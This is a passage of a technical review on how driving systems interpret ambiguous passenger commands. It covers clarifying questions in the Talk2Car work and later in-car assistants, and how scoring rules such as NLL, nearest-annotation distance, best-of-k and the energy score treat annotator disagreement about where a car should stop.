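| Does not ask, has the wrong object | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| Asks, and shows the right object | 32.3 | 28.7 |
| Asks, but does not show the right object | 11.5 | 12.3 |

Only about one in four questions would let the passenger correct a wrong choice. Of every 100 commands, about 44 lead to a question. A single copy that considers 16 objects finds the right one for 66.1% of the test commands, and the four copies agree on the right object for 45.7%, so a single copy must already be right for roughly 20 of those 44. In another 11.5, the right object is not on the screen. That leaves about 12 where the passenger's answer would correct the choice. This estimate is approximate because it combines results from the validation and test sets.

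The 10 or so wrong objects that the car never asks about are a more serious problem. Every copy chose the same wrong object, so the passenger would get no warning unless the car also displayed its choice.

### What the 12.6% measures

Deruyttere and colleagues report in their abstract that URS improves identification of the right object by 12.6%. This figure is in percentage points and covers only a difficult part of the test set, where the image contains several objects of the same category as the one the passenger meant. In their conclusion, they report an absolute increase of 9% for the whole dataset. The online abstract has a formatting label containing the words "ambiguous-absolute-increase" where the 12.6% figure should be.

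The overall gain is easy to misread. It is nine percentage points on a starting accuracy of 68.6%, a relative improvement of about 13%, whereas the gains of 6% and 8% for question wording in the same abstract are relative.

The gain was 12.1 points for the most distant objects, 7.8 for the longest commands and 5.9 for the shortest. URS therefore helped most where the program performed worst, and these are not necessarily the cases where people would disagree.

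No real or simulated passenger answered questions in these tests. The researchers assumed that the passenger would always pick the right object if it was among the candidates, so they counted those cases as correct and the rest as errors. The score therefore does not depend on how the question is worded or whether a passenger could understand it.

The result is therefore an upper limit on what choosing from the list can achieve. Real passengers may touch the wrong box or answer too late. But a passenger who sees two wrong men on the screen could also say "neither, the one by the bus stop", and the score does not count such corrections.

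Part of the gain also comes from the ensemble. The researchers compared URS with a single program, but an ensemble of five copies that considered 32 objects reached about 70% without asking the passenger anything, more than one percentage point above the best single copy.

### Writing the question

Deruyttere and colleagues needed example descriptions before their system could describe the candidates in words. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a short description of each object that a Talk2Car command refers to, making sure it fitted no other object in the image. The workers also recorded the object's colour, its action and whether it was to the left, to the right or in front. The resulting dataset, Talk2Car-Expr, has 11,959 descriptions averaging 6.9 words.

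The researchers trained a generator, A-REG, on these descriptions. It receives the image, the type of object and the three attributes, which other programs predict with accuracies between 72% and 79%. It also receives the object's rank by distance among similar objects, measured by lidar, so it can write "first white car on right". During training, a penalty discourages descriptions that fit another object in the scene equally well. URS then joins the descriptions into a question with "Do you mean" and "or".

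Mechanical Turk workers judged the results. They saw an image with a box around one object and the descriptions generated for all the candidates, then marked which descriptions fitted the boxed object. The table compares the best version of A-REG with two earlier generators, SLR and SR. "Same wording" is the share of images in which every candidate got the same description.

| Generator | Correct, four copies | Same wording, four copies | Correct, five copies | Same wording, five copies |
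| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SR | 68% | 10% | 69% | 12% |
| SLR | 69% | 9% | 65% | 10% |
| A-REG | 70% | 22% | 77% | 37% |

A-REG's descriptions fit their objects slightly better, but they often do not distinguish one object from another. In more than a third of the images from the five-copy system, the passenger would hear something like "Do you mean the first car on the right or the first car on the right?" The five-copy system probably has this problem more often because its filter leaves only objects of one kind. Deruyttere and colleagues consider repeated wording more acceptable than the earlier generators' errors, such as describing a truck as a construction worker. But when the wording is repeated, the passenger can answer only by looking at the boxes on the screen.

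A-REG is faster than the earlier generators. With four copies, going from command to question takes about 0.29 seconds, compared with 0.73 for SLR and 1.45 for SR. The passenger's reply will usually take longer than any of these. A car at 30 km/h covers 26.5 metres, the average distance to a marked destination in Talk2Car-Destination, in just over three seconds. The researchers do not specify how the car should drive while it waits.

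### The survey

The design followed a survey of 254 people recruited through LinkedIn, Facebook and mailing lists. The researchers asked respondents to imagine saying "pick up that person" when two people were in front of the car, and then to choose the option that would make them more confident in the car's abilities. Of the respondents, 54.9% chose a display together with a written or spoken question, 38.7% chose the display alone and 6.3% chose neither. A chart in the appendix gives 55.3%, 38.5% and 6.2% instead.

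These answers concern confidence, not convenience or speed. The respondents judged a single scene in which a question was clearly reasonable. Nobody asked them how they would feel about a car that responds to more than 40% of their commands with a question. They were also an unusual group, since about 64% had a master's degree or doctorate and nearly half were between 25 and 29.

To reply, 53.1% preferred a touch screen and 46.9% preferred to speak. The share who would not trust riding in a self-driving car fell from 36.8% to 30.4% if they could give it commands.

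### Questions about clear commands

URS asks the passenger a question when its copies disagree, which can happen even when a person would find the command clear. In one of the researchers' examples, the passenger says, "Change lanes and get behind the white car", and the system's uncertainty comes from its trouble telling a white car from a yellow one. A person who can see the colours would not need to ask. PDPC showed the same weakness when it spread its heatmap over several people although the command described only one.

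Some questions may involve only one object. The detector can draw two overlapping boxes around one vehicle, and if the copies split their votes between the boxes, the passenger has to choose between two descriptions of the same vehicle. Deruyttere and colleagues name overlapping boxes as one reason for identical descriptions, and they left out scenes with more than one box around the intended object when they asked people to judge the questions.

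With a better object-finding program, the system would ask fewer needless questions, or could ask none on this benchmark. E3AD finds the right object for about 80% of the test commands in one attempt, whereas URS reaches about 78% on the validation commands even when the passenger always answers correctly.

Ensemble voting can also stay silent when a question is needed. Suppose "park near him" fits two men equally well, and a share *p* of all possible copies would choose the first man. The probability that four copies agree, so that the car does not ask, is

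*p*⁴ + (1 − *p*)⁴.

If each copy is equally likely to choose either man, *p* is ½ and the car doesn't ask one time in eight. But all the copies are trained on the same data. If passengers in the training set usually meant the nearer person, most copies may choose the nearer man here too. With *p* = 0.8, the car doesn't ask 41% of the time, and with *p* = 0.95, 81%. More training can make this worse, because the copies will more consistently choose the man most passengers would mean, even when this passenger meant the other one.

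Talk2Car cannot show how often either failure happens. Measuring that would require several people to read each command without seeing the box and choose the object they thought the passenger meant. Researchers could then check whether URS asks about the commands those people disagree on. The existing tests reward a question whenever the recorded object is on the list, even if a person would not have needed to ask.

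### A known object and an unknown destination

URS asks only about objects. If Joe is the only man in view, it cannot ask which free space beside him the passenger prefers, or which sense of "park" they mean.

Some commands indicate a place and contain no object to ask about. If a passenger says "over there" and points at the kerb, a list of highlighted people and cars doesn't help. A spoken interface can also mishear the command, and *Vision and Language* warns that this can change the car's interpretation without the passenger noticing. URS will not ask the passenger if the copies agree about the misheard sentence.

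The restriction to objects can also lead to unnecessary questions. Another of the researchers' examples is "After that signaling cone, turn left", with several cones in view. They suggest asking whether the passenger means the first, second or last cone. But if the road has only one left turn beyond the cones, all three answers lead to the same path. URS cannot detect this because it compares the objects' probabilities without computing where the car would go for each one.

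A system could give each candidate object to a destination model such as PDPC, compare the resulting heatmaps, and ask the passenger only if they differed. It could then show possible stopping places instead of boxes around people. The Leuven group had built both the Uncertainty Resolving System and PDPC by the end of 2021, but did not test them together in either of its two papers.

### Driving systems that ask, 2025–2026

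Little work since then has continued in this direction. No driving system from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask a passenger which object or place they meant. The closest systems ask about driving style or safety.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a simulated taxi that asks the passenger to confirm every request. A language model classifies each request as an instruction to drive faster, drive more carefully or stop, then outputs the question "You want me to [action], is this correct?" The simulated road has one lane in each direction and the car can only change its speed, so the passenger cannot specify a place.

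The model classified 32 of 33 test requests correctly. It mistook the other, a request to stop, for a request for gentler driving. A passenger could correct this by answering no, but the experiment scored only the questions and included no replies. Because the car confirms every request, it must also ask and wait for an answer before it brakes, even though Braoui and colleagues intend the stop command for emergencies.

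Another system is meant to ask for clarification when a command might be dangerous. In *Jev with Foresight*, Qu, Chen and Labi (2026) use Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Jev estimates the probability that a passenger is asking the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law. The car refuses the command if the probability is 80% or more, and holds it "for clarification" if the probability is between 20% and 80%. In the simulation, the car doesn't ask anyone about a held command and doesn't carry it out.

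The researchers tested this step on 138 written commands, and Jev blocked all 23 unsafe ones and none of the 105 safe ones. Of the remaining ten, which have no correct answer, it held 30% and refused none, while OpenAI's GPT-6-luna held 40% and refused 37%. Jev held a command to stay "glued to the bumper of the car ahead", which is clear in meaning and doubtful only in safety. It would not hold "Park near him", because stopping near either man would be safe. Jev can recognise requests to stop, change lanes or let another car merge, but it has no option for choosing between two people.

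Qu and colleagues write that earlier language-guided driving systems map an instruction to a behaviour. Recent tests mostly check for the same thing. *Language2Drive*, for example, defines instruction following as choosing and carrying out the requested behaviour from among those that are safe, legal and feasible. If a request is unsafe or impossible, the car should respond safely, but the definition does not mention asking what the passenger meant.

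Clarifying questions are more common in research on in-car assistants, which control things like doors, music and air conditioning. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 202 scenarios in which a model must choose among seven responses, including carrying out the request, refusing and asking for clarification. Asking for clarification is correct in 20 of them.

| Model | Clarifications missed, out of 20 | Correct responses, all 202 scenarios |
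| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 40.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 83.2% |
| Gemini Flash | 2 | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 89.1% |

The stronger models usually recognised that a request was incomplete. Afroze and colleagues scored only whether a model decided to ask, so the results do not show whether its question would have been useful. Each model also received an accurate written description of the situation, whereas a driving system has to work out from camera images that two men are present. Much of URS's uncertainty comes from that step.

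*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests assistants in longer conversations, with a language model playing the user. According to *TRACE* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, the assistant should resolve an ambiguity itself where possible and ask the user only when necessary. Even leading models succeeded consistently on fewer than half of these tasks. *LoCar* (2026) also assesses whether an assistant asks a good follow-up question instead of making assumptions. In *ClarifyVC*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated training dialogues about vague in-car commands and report that models trained on them were up to 20% better at resolving ambiguity.

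Waymo added Google's Gemini assistant to its Ojai robotaxi in August 2026, and passengers can ask the assistant to pull over, according to Android Authority's *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (2026). Awan (2026) reports in *Waymo adds Gemini AI and new user interface to Ojai robotaxi* that the driving system operates independently of the assistant. The driving system therefore presumably chooses where to stop.

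Research outside driving shows more clearly how much an answer can help. *Ask-to-Clarify*, a robotics framework from 2025, resolves an ambiguous instruction through several rounds of dialogue before the robot moves. *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (2026) measures how such dialogue affects finding the right object in an image. For 232 ambiguous instructions, the model Qwen3-VL found the object in 69.4% of cases with the dialogue and 37.9% with the instruction alone. Replacing the dialogue with irrelevant text also gave 37.9%, so the improvement came from the dialogue's content and not from the extra words. For 248 clear instructions, the model scored 87.9% with the dialogue and 87.5% without it.

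## What each scoring rule credits when annotators disagree

The same prediction can score perfectly under one dataset's scoring rule and very badly under another's. Suppose three people mark where the car should stop for the command "park near him", where "him" is Joe. Two mark A, a free space just before Joe, and one marks B, a free space 20 metres further along the kerb. Parked vans fill the gap between A and B.

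The table scores seven predictions under each rule. To keep the arithmetic simple, every prediction puts probability only at A, B or the midpoint. The last two columns show the average error in a dataset with only one recorded drive, depending on where that driver stopped.

| Prediction | Distance to nearest mark | Average NLL | Majority vote | Region over A and B | Drive to A | Drive to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
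| Certain of A | 0 m | infinite | right | right | 0 m | 20 m |
| 99% A, 1% B | 0 m | 1.54 | right | right | 0.2 m | 19.8 m |
| ⅔ A, ⅓ B | 0 m | 0.64 | right | right | 6.7 m | 13.3 m |
| ½ A, ½ B | 0 m | 0.69 | tie | right | 10 m | 10 m |
| 1% A, 99% B | 0 m | 3.07 | wrong | right | 19.8 m | 0.2 m |
| Certain of B | 0 m | infinite | wrong | right | 20 m | 0 m |
| Certain of the midpoint | 10 m | infinite | wrong | wrong | 10 m | 10 m |

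Nearest-annotation scoring, which Talk2Car-Destination uses, gives zero error to every prediction in this example except the midpoint. It correctly penalizes the midpoint, which would put the car on top of the vans, but it gives a model that assigns no probability to B the same score as one that predicts the annotators' 2:1 split.

NLL gives these predictions different scores. Averaged over the three marks, as in PDPC's training, it is lowest when the model puts ⅔ on A and only slightly higher for an even split. If the model is 99% sure of A, the one mark at B raises the average sharply, and if it is 99% sure of B, the average is about twice as high again. Complete certainty makes the average infinite because at least one annotator chose a place to which the model gave no probability.

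Under a majority vote, A is the only right answer, and a model is correct if it gives A the highest probability. B counts as a mistake, just as the pavement would. Region scoring, as in the Pointing Game, accepts both places if the reviewers included both, regardless of how many people preferred each. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score also accepts several answers, but could give A and B different grades.

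With a single recorded drive, a model's score depends on which driver was recorded. If two drivers in three would stop at A, a model certain of A has an average error of 6.7 metres over many such drives. A model that correctly predicts the 2:1 split scores worse, with an average error of 8.9 metres.

### Proper scoring rules

Proper scoring rules avoid this problem. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can expect no better score than the one they get by reporting what they really believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Both definitions concern averages over many outcomes, because a wrong forecast can score well by luck on a single outcome.

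NLL is strictly proper. To see why, suppose a model has ⅔ on A and considers raising this to ¾. Its loss on each mark at A falls by 0.118, and its loss on a mark at B rises by 0.288. With two marks at A for each one at B, the gain is 0.236 and the cost is 0.288, so the change doesn't pay. In general, if people choose place *i* with probability *qᵢ* and the model predicts *pᵢ*, the expected NLL exceeds its lowest possible value by

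Σᵢ *qᵢ* log(*qᵢ*/*pᵢ*),

which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

Nearest-annotation distance is not proper. The table shows only a tie, because both places already have marks. But a model has to make its prediction before it knows where the marks are. Suppose three new annotators each choose A with probability ⅔. All three choose B in 1 case out of 27, so a model certain of A has an expected error of 20/27, or 0.74 metres. All three choose A in 8 cases out of 27, which gives a model certain of B an expected error of 5.93 metres. The model that predicts the true shares draws two-thirds of its points from A and one-third from B, so its expected error is

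⅔ × 0.74 + ⅓ × 5.93 = 2.47 metres.

Any rule that scores points drawn from a prediction one at a time and then averages the scores has the same problem. A mixture can never score higher than the best single point in it, so the best strategy is to put all the probability on that point. Talk2Car-Destination also reports the shares of points within 2 and 4 metres of a mark, which are averages of this kind. Gneiting and Raftery conclude that a similar score from weather forecasting, the probability that a forecast gives to a neighbourhood of the observed value, is not proper either.

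Counting how often people choose the model's most probable place is proper but not strictly proper. Reporting ⅔ on A gets the best possible expected score, but so does reporting 99%. If the dataset reduces the marks to a majority label, even using NLL can't restore the lost information. If there are only two possible manoeuvres and one person in five would choose the first, it wins a vote among three people only about 10% of the time. A model trained on the winning labels would therefore learn a probability of about 10% instead of 20%.

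A proper rule ranks the true distribution first, but it may rank the wrong ones in a surprising order. Suppose a model can output only one bell curve, with a fixed standard deviation of 1 metre. The NLL then grows with the squared distance to each mark. A curve at the midpoint, on top of the vans, scores 51.8, which is better than the 68.5 for a curve centred on A, because the mark at B is 20 standard deviations from A. Letting the model widen its curve would lower both scores, but the best centre would still be the average of the marks, 6.7 metres from A.

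### Training with one rule and reporting another

Grujicic and colleagues trained their destination model, PDPC, with average negative log-likelihood (NLL), a strictly proper scoring rule, but its published test scores all use distances to the nearest annotated destination. These scores don't reward the model for matching the distribution of the annotators' choices.

The baseline that outputs a single point had an advantage over PDPC on mean error, because it was trained to minimise the distance from that point to the nearest mark, which is almost exactly what mean error measures. It slightly beat the full version of PDPC on mean error but did much worse on the share of points within 2 metres, which neither model was trained on.

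The researchers may have chosen distances because they can be calculated for every model in the comparison. PDPC gives a probability density for any point on the map, but the adapted GoalGAN and Endpoint VAE generate sample points, and the single-point baseline has no distribution. NLL would be infinite for the single point and hard to calculate for the generators.

The choice of measure matters most for the trimmed versions of PDPC. Keeping only the heaviest curves improved the reported scores, but Grujicic and colleagues acknowledge that it can also remove alternative destinations.

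Suppose a model puts 60% on A, 30% on B and 10% on a field 40 metres from the nearest mark. Its average distance to the nearest mark is 4 metres and its NLL is 0.74. Discarding the field and rescaling the rest lowers the distance to zero and the NLL to 0.64, so both scores improve. Discarding B as well leaves the distance at zero but makes the NLL infinite. If nobody had marked B, removing it would have improved the distance score.

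The curves PDPC discards may often have been outliers like the field, and Grujicic and colleagues show a case where trimming removed nothing of value. For "Slow down, a car is in front of you", the heatmap has one bright area whether it uses all the curves or only eight.

The published averages allow a rough check. Keeping 32 curves raised the share of points within 2 metres of a mark from 28.45% to 29.88%. If trimming removed a similar share of probability for every command, that share must have been at least 4.8%, since 95.2% of 29.88 is 28.45. The mean error fell by only 0.39 metres, so on that assumption the discarded probability was on average no more than about 16 metres from the nearest mark. Some of it may have been far off the road, but an average of 16 metres would also fit free spaces a little further along the street. Comparing the NLL of the test marks before and after trimming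 would help to settle this. The NLL should rise sharply wherever trimming removed a place that an annotator had chosen, but it would not reveal the removal of acceptable places that nobody marked.

### Best-of-k measures

Researchers who predict where other road users will go have faced a similar problem for longer. Because a recording shows only one path, they commonly let a model submit several predictions and score the closest. For *k* predicted end points ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ and a recorded end point *y*, the minimum final displacement error is

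minFDE = minⱼ ‖ŷⱼ − *y*‖.

The version for whole paths, minADE, takes the lowest ADE among the *k* predicted paths. Best-of-*k* measures like this one compare several predictions with one human answer, whereas nearest-annotation scoring compares each prediction with several human answers.

Under best-of-*k* scoring, a model that submits both A and B gets zero error whether the driver stopped at A or B. With six attempts, it could place the other four in a river without raising its error. In *Social-Implicit*, Mohamed, Zhu and colleagues (2022) criticise best-of-*k* scoring because it leaves out most of the predictions, and show that it can fail to detect a shift in the predicted distribution.

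The number of attempts also changes which distribution scores best. Suppose a model draws *k* points at random, each with probability *w* of being A, and the driver stops at A two times out of three. The expected error of the closest point is

20 × [⅔(1 − *w*)ᵏ + ⅓*w*ᵏ] metres.

| Number of attempts, *k* | Share on A with the lowest expected error |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 59% |
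| 6 | 53% |
| 20 | 51% |

With one attempt, the model should always choose A. With many attempts, it should choose A and B almost equally often, because plenty of attempts will land on A anyway and the main risk is that none land on B. With two attempts (*k* = 2), it should choose each place in proportion to its true share.

Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, studied training a model on the closest of many samples. They proved that, for a smooth distribution, the density that scores best under this rule is approximately proportional to the square root of the true density, so an area four times as likely as another gets only twice the density. The square root also did best when they tested it with 50,000 draws from a bell curve and 256 predictions at a time. They warn that comparing models by this measure favours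 blurrier predictions, and recommend reporting log-likelihood as well.

The distortion depends on how many values the model predicts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, analysed models in which one car follows another with some randomness. In a bell-curve example scored by squared error, when the model gets many attempts, the score favours a width √(1 + 2/*K*) times the true width, where *K* is the number of values in the output. For a position on a map, *K* is 2 and the predicted spread is 41% too wide, the same widening as taking the square root of the true density. For a path of six positions, *K* is 12 and the spread is only 8% too wide.

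Another objection concerns use on the road. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* points out that a car cannot tell in advance which of its predictions is the most accurate. This 2026 study therefore averages the error over 20 predictions. The average avoids rewarding one lucky guess, but it penalises every difference between the predictions. Zhou and colleagues show that the expected squared error is

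(error in the predicted mean)² + predicted variance + true variance.

A model can reduce the middle term to zero by making all its predictions identical, even when real drivers vary. Scoring only the average of the predicted paths removes this incentive, but the score doesn't measure whether the predicted spread is right.

The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes several measures that also use *p*, the confidence a model assigns to its closest prediction. Probabilistic miss rate counts a miss as 1 and a hit as 1 − *p*. In the example, a model that submits both places, with confidence *w* in A, has an expected penalty of ⅔(1 − *w*) + ⅓*w*, which is lowest when *w* = 1. Brier-minFDE instead adds (1 − *p*)² to the distance, and the expected value of this added term is lowest when *w* equals A's true share of ⅔.

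With three places, the squared version rewards a model for reporting the wrong probabilities. If drivers choose the places 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a model gets the best expected score by reporting about 61%, 36% and 3%. The full Brier score, which Gneiting and Raftery list among the strictly proper rules, avoids this by adding the squared probabilities of the places the driver did not choose.

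### One model with two sets of answers

In motion forecasting, the choice of measure has affected how researchers build their models. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, describe two incompatible strategies. To lower minFDE, a model should concentrate its six predictions where the road user will most likely be, because small differences in distance count. To lower the miss rate, it should spread them out, because one prediction inside a tolerance window is enough and a second adds nothing. Some teams train a separate model for each measure.

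Knoche and colleagues instead trained one model on NLL and chose its six answers afterwards. They drew many end points from the predicted distribution and searched for the six that would do best on a given measure if that distribution were correct. On Waymo's motion-forecasting test set, choosing answers for distance gave a minFDE of 1.03 metres and a miss rate of 12.0%. Choosing them for coverage from the same predicted distribution gave 1.33 metres and 9.0%.

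They also compared NLL with winner-takes-all training, which adjusts only the prediction closest to the recorded path. On the validation data, winner-takes-all had a lower minFDE when the models' paths were scored directly, at 1.05 metres against 1.22 for the best NLL version. After the search for six good answers, the NLL model improved to 1.02 metres, while the winner-takes-all model got slightly worse, at 1.08. The winner-takes-all model's paths were well placed, but its probabilities were less reliable. In *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators*, Letzelter, Perera and colleagues (2024) likewise treat the best way to obtain uncertainty estimates from such models as an open question.

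The same separation would suit Talk2Car-Destination. A model could learn the distribution of marks with NLL, and a later step could choose where to stop or which few places to show the passenger. PDPC's trimming is similar, but it changes the distribution itself, regardless of which places the discarded curves represented.

### Measuring in both directions

With several human answers, researchers can also reverse the comparison and measure how close the predictions come to each answer. In *The Garden of Forking Paths*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2019) created a dataset of 127 situations in which people steered a simulated pedestrian from the same starting situation to different destinations, with an average of 5.9 human paths per situation. The evaluation finds the closest of 20 predictions to each human path, then averages these errors.

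In the two-place example, a model certain of A has an error of 0 for two marks and 20 metres for the third, or 6.7 metres on average. Its error was zero under nearest-annotation scoring. A model that puts 99% probability on A has an 18% chance of including B among 20 random draws, so its expected error is 5.5 metres. Models that put ⅔ or ½ on A almost always draw both places, so they have practically no error.

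This comparison penalises missing a human answer but ignores predictions that match none, while the one in Talk2Car-Destination does the reverse. Reporting both would show whether a model never predicts B, which is a human answer, and whether it also predicts the field, which is not. Neither would show whether the model predicts the human answers in the right proportions.

Liang and colleagues wrote that there was no agreed measure for predictions of several possible paths for a person, and reported NLL alongside the distances. NLL separated the models much more clearly. Their model's distance error was about 10% below that of Social GAN, an earlier generator of varied paths, but its NLL for the first predicted step was 2.2, against 10.0 for Social GAN. Their dataset is less suited to testing the share for each destination, because the researchers chose the destinations and told people to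 walk to them, so the number of paths to a doorway does not show how many people would have chosen to go there.

### The energy score

A measure called the energy score combines distances in metres with strict propriety. For a prediction *P* and one human mark *y*, it is

ES(*P*, *y*) = E‖*X* − *y*‖ − ½ E‖*X* − *X*′‖,

where *X* and *X*′ are two points drawn independently from the prediction and E means the average over many draws. Lower is better. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) explains the two parts in plain terms. A prediction collapsed to one point would minimise the distance in the first part, while the second gives credit for admitting uncertainty.

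Averaged over the two marks at A and the one at B, the energy score is 4.4 metres for a model that puts ⅔ of its probability on A and ⅓ on B, and 5.0 for an even split. Putting all the probability on A scores 6.7, on the midpoint 10 and on B 13.3. Like NLL, the energy score is best for the model that matches the true shares, but it also distinguishes the midpoint from certainty about A or B. For a model that outputs only one point, the second part of the score is zero, so the score is the average distance from that point to the three marks. The energy score could therefore be used to compare the single-point baseline, the generators and PDPC, with sample points like those the Talk2Car-Destination evaluation already draws.

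Recent work on motion prediction has begun to use such scores. *Schrödinger's Cat* (2026) reports the energy score alongside minADE for predicted motion in images. *AeroCast* (2026), which predicts the paths of flying obstacles, reports a related proper score and a calibration test in addition to its best-of-five errors. The test checks, for example, whether a region meant to contain 90% of outcomes does contain 90% of them.

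The experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which used repeated drives by 11 drivers, is the closest parallel to having several marks for one command. Among the measures that need only simulated paths, the energy score produced the fitted models that best predicted the distribution of new drives. The predicted ranges were still too narrow, and the models missed sustained disturbances. A good scoring rule could select the best settings for a model, but could not make up for behaviour the model could not produce.

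*Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) reports that critics have found the energy score insensitive to errors in how the predicted quantities depend on one another. This matters more for a path, where each position depends on the last, than for a single destination. When a model provides an explicit density, as PDPC does, Zhou and colleagues recommend likelihood instead. However, one mark far from every predicted curve can dominate the average NLL, whereas the energy score grows only in proportion to distance.

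Both scores also penalise errors equally or almost equally in every direction, unless the model's own distribution treats directions differently. But stopping 4 metres short of A may leave the car beside an empty kerb, while stopping 4 metres to the side may block a cycle lane. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) argues more generally that predictions with equal scores can lead to very different driving decisions, and proposes measures that account for how a prediction would affect the car's plan.

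### What three marks can miss

No scoring rule can give credit for an answer that is absent from the data, unless a region or another annotation covers it. Suppose one person in five would read a command in a particular way. The probability that three independent annotators all miss this reading is

0.8³ = 0.512,

or 51%. With five annotators it is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and it takes 14 to bring it below 5%. If only one person in ten holds the reading, three annotators miss it 73% of the time.

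When the reading appears among three marks, it makes up at least a third of them, so it looks more common than it is. Agreement among three people is also weak evidence that others would agree. If only 37% of people would choose a place, three annotators would still all mark it about 5% of the time.

In Talk2Car-Destination, these figures apply to disagreements over which manoeuvre to make or which of several equally good parking spaces to use, but not over who "him" refers to, because every annotator saw a box around the intended man.

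A strictly proper rule can still work with few marks per command, or even one, when there are many commands. Across similar scenes, a reading held by one person in five will make up about a fifth of all the marks, and models that give it about that much probability will score best on NLL. A single recorded drive per command is therefore less of a problem for learning a distribution than it appears from the distance scores, provided that the dataset contains many similar scenes and the model can recognise them as similar.

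Three marks on a single command are a poor test of which model is better. If the true split between A and B is 2:1, a model that predicts an even split gets a better NLL than the correct model whenever at most one of the three annotators chooses A, which happens 26% of the time. The correct model's average advantage is only 0.057 per mark, and the standard deviation of the difference is about six times as large. The advantage reaches twice its standard error after roughly 130 marks, or 45 such commands.

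Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) studied this limitation more systematically in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*. They tested five common proper scoring rules on 19 kinds of forecasting error and measured how often each rule detected the error from a limited number of samples. Some basic errors went undetected under realistic conditions, even though a proper rule ranks the true distribution first on average.

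The best use of extra annotation therefore depends on its purpose. The Talk2Car-Destination test set has three marks for each of its 2,439 commands, or 7,317 in total, which is enough to compare models on average. The same number of marks would provide 14 for each of about 520 commands. That set would cover fewer scenes, but it would usually show whether a second place or manoeuvre was a real alternative for a particular command, and roughly how many people would choose it.

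## Noise, latitude or a reason to ask

Suppose fourteen people mark where the car should stop for "park near him", and about a third choose a different place from the rest. The car could treat the minority's marks as mistakes and go where most people pointed. It could treat both places as acceptable and take whichever is easier to reach. Or it could treat the command as unclear and ask the passenger. Each response suits some commands, but the marks can look the same in all three cases.

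### Disagreement as error

Much of machine learning assumes that every item has one correct answer. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express this assumption as

*Y* = μ + ε,

where μ is the true answer for an item, *Y* is the answer an annotator gave and ε is the error. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the mean of *n* marks has only 1/*n* of the variance of a single mark. Voting does something similar for labels. If each of three annotators has an 80% chance of choosing the right one of two manoeuvres, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates the annotators' reliability together with the true labels, so a careful annotator can count for more than a careless one.

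The best argument for this approach is that people make many mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) measured this by having annotators check their own work. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a short explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations made sense, including their own, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

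By this standard, 37.6% of the sentence pairs had at least one wrong label. In one pair, the first sentence gives a newspaper price that might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second puts the price at up to $5. One annotator first decided that the second sentence followed from the first, but later rejected that answer, as did the other three. The rate is probably higher than usual because the researchers took the pairs from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

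Error seems to explain less of the disagreement when people judge which of two chatbot answers is better. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two such datasets, but error alone explained fewer than a quarter of these cases. Clearer instructions and better training can reduce errors but cannot remove disagreement that comes from real ambiguity.

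No comparable figure exists for driving commands. The Talk2Car-Destination workers never reviewed their own rectangles, so nobody knows how many they would have withdrawn.

### Disagreement as a range of answers

In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty reject the idea of a single correct answer. They argue that outside mathematics, truth is relative and closely tied to agreement, and that a crowd's annotations can represent the range of reasonable interpretations. According to *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), datasets usually hide this range because they have too few annotators to capture it or because they force a consensus, for example by majority vote. Talk2Car-Destination has only three annotators per command and settles the manoeuvre by a vote.

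In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses the term "human label variation" for differences in labels that come from disagreement, subjectivity or several plausible answers. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, criticise the "ground truth" paradigm for still treating disagreement as technical noise.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether noise could explain the disagreement between annotators. They showed each of about 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who moved a slider to indicate how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. After they removed unreliable workers and a few unusable pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. They reasoned that if the disagreement were only noise, the ratings for each pair should form one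 bell curve around the true answer, with a wider curve for harder pairs.

They held back ten ratings per pair and fitted both a single Gaussian and a mixture of Gaussians to the rest. For most pairs, the two models predicted the held-back ratings about equally well. Where they differed, the mixture almost always predicted better, so its extra peaks were not just chance patterns in the ratings used for fitting. Some disagreement therefore persists with new annotators, and averaging the ratings would hide it.

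The same test could work for destinations, but it would need dozens of marks per command. Even then, stable peaks would be evidence against noise but not evidence for latitude, since they could also come from annotators reading the command differently.

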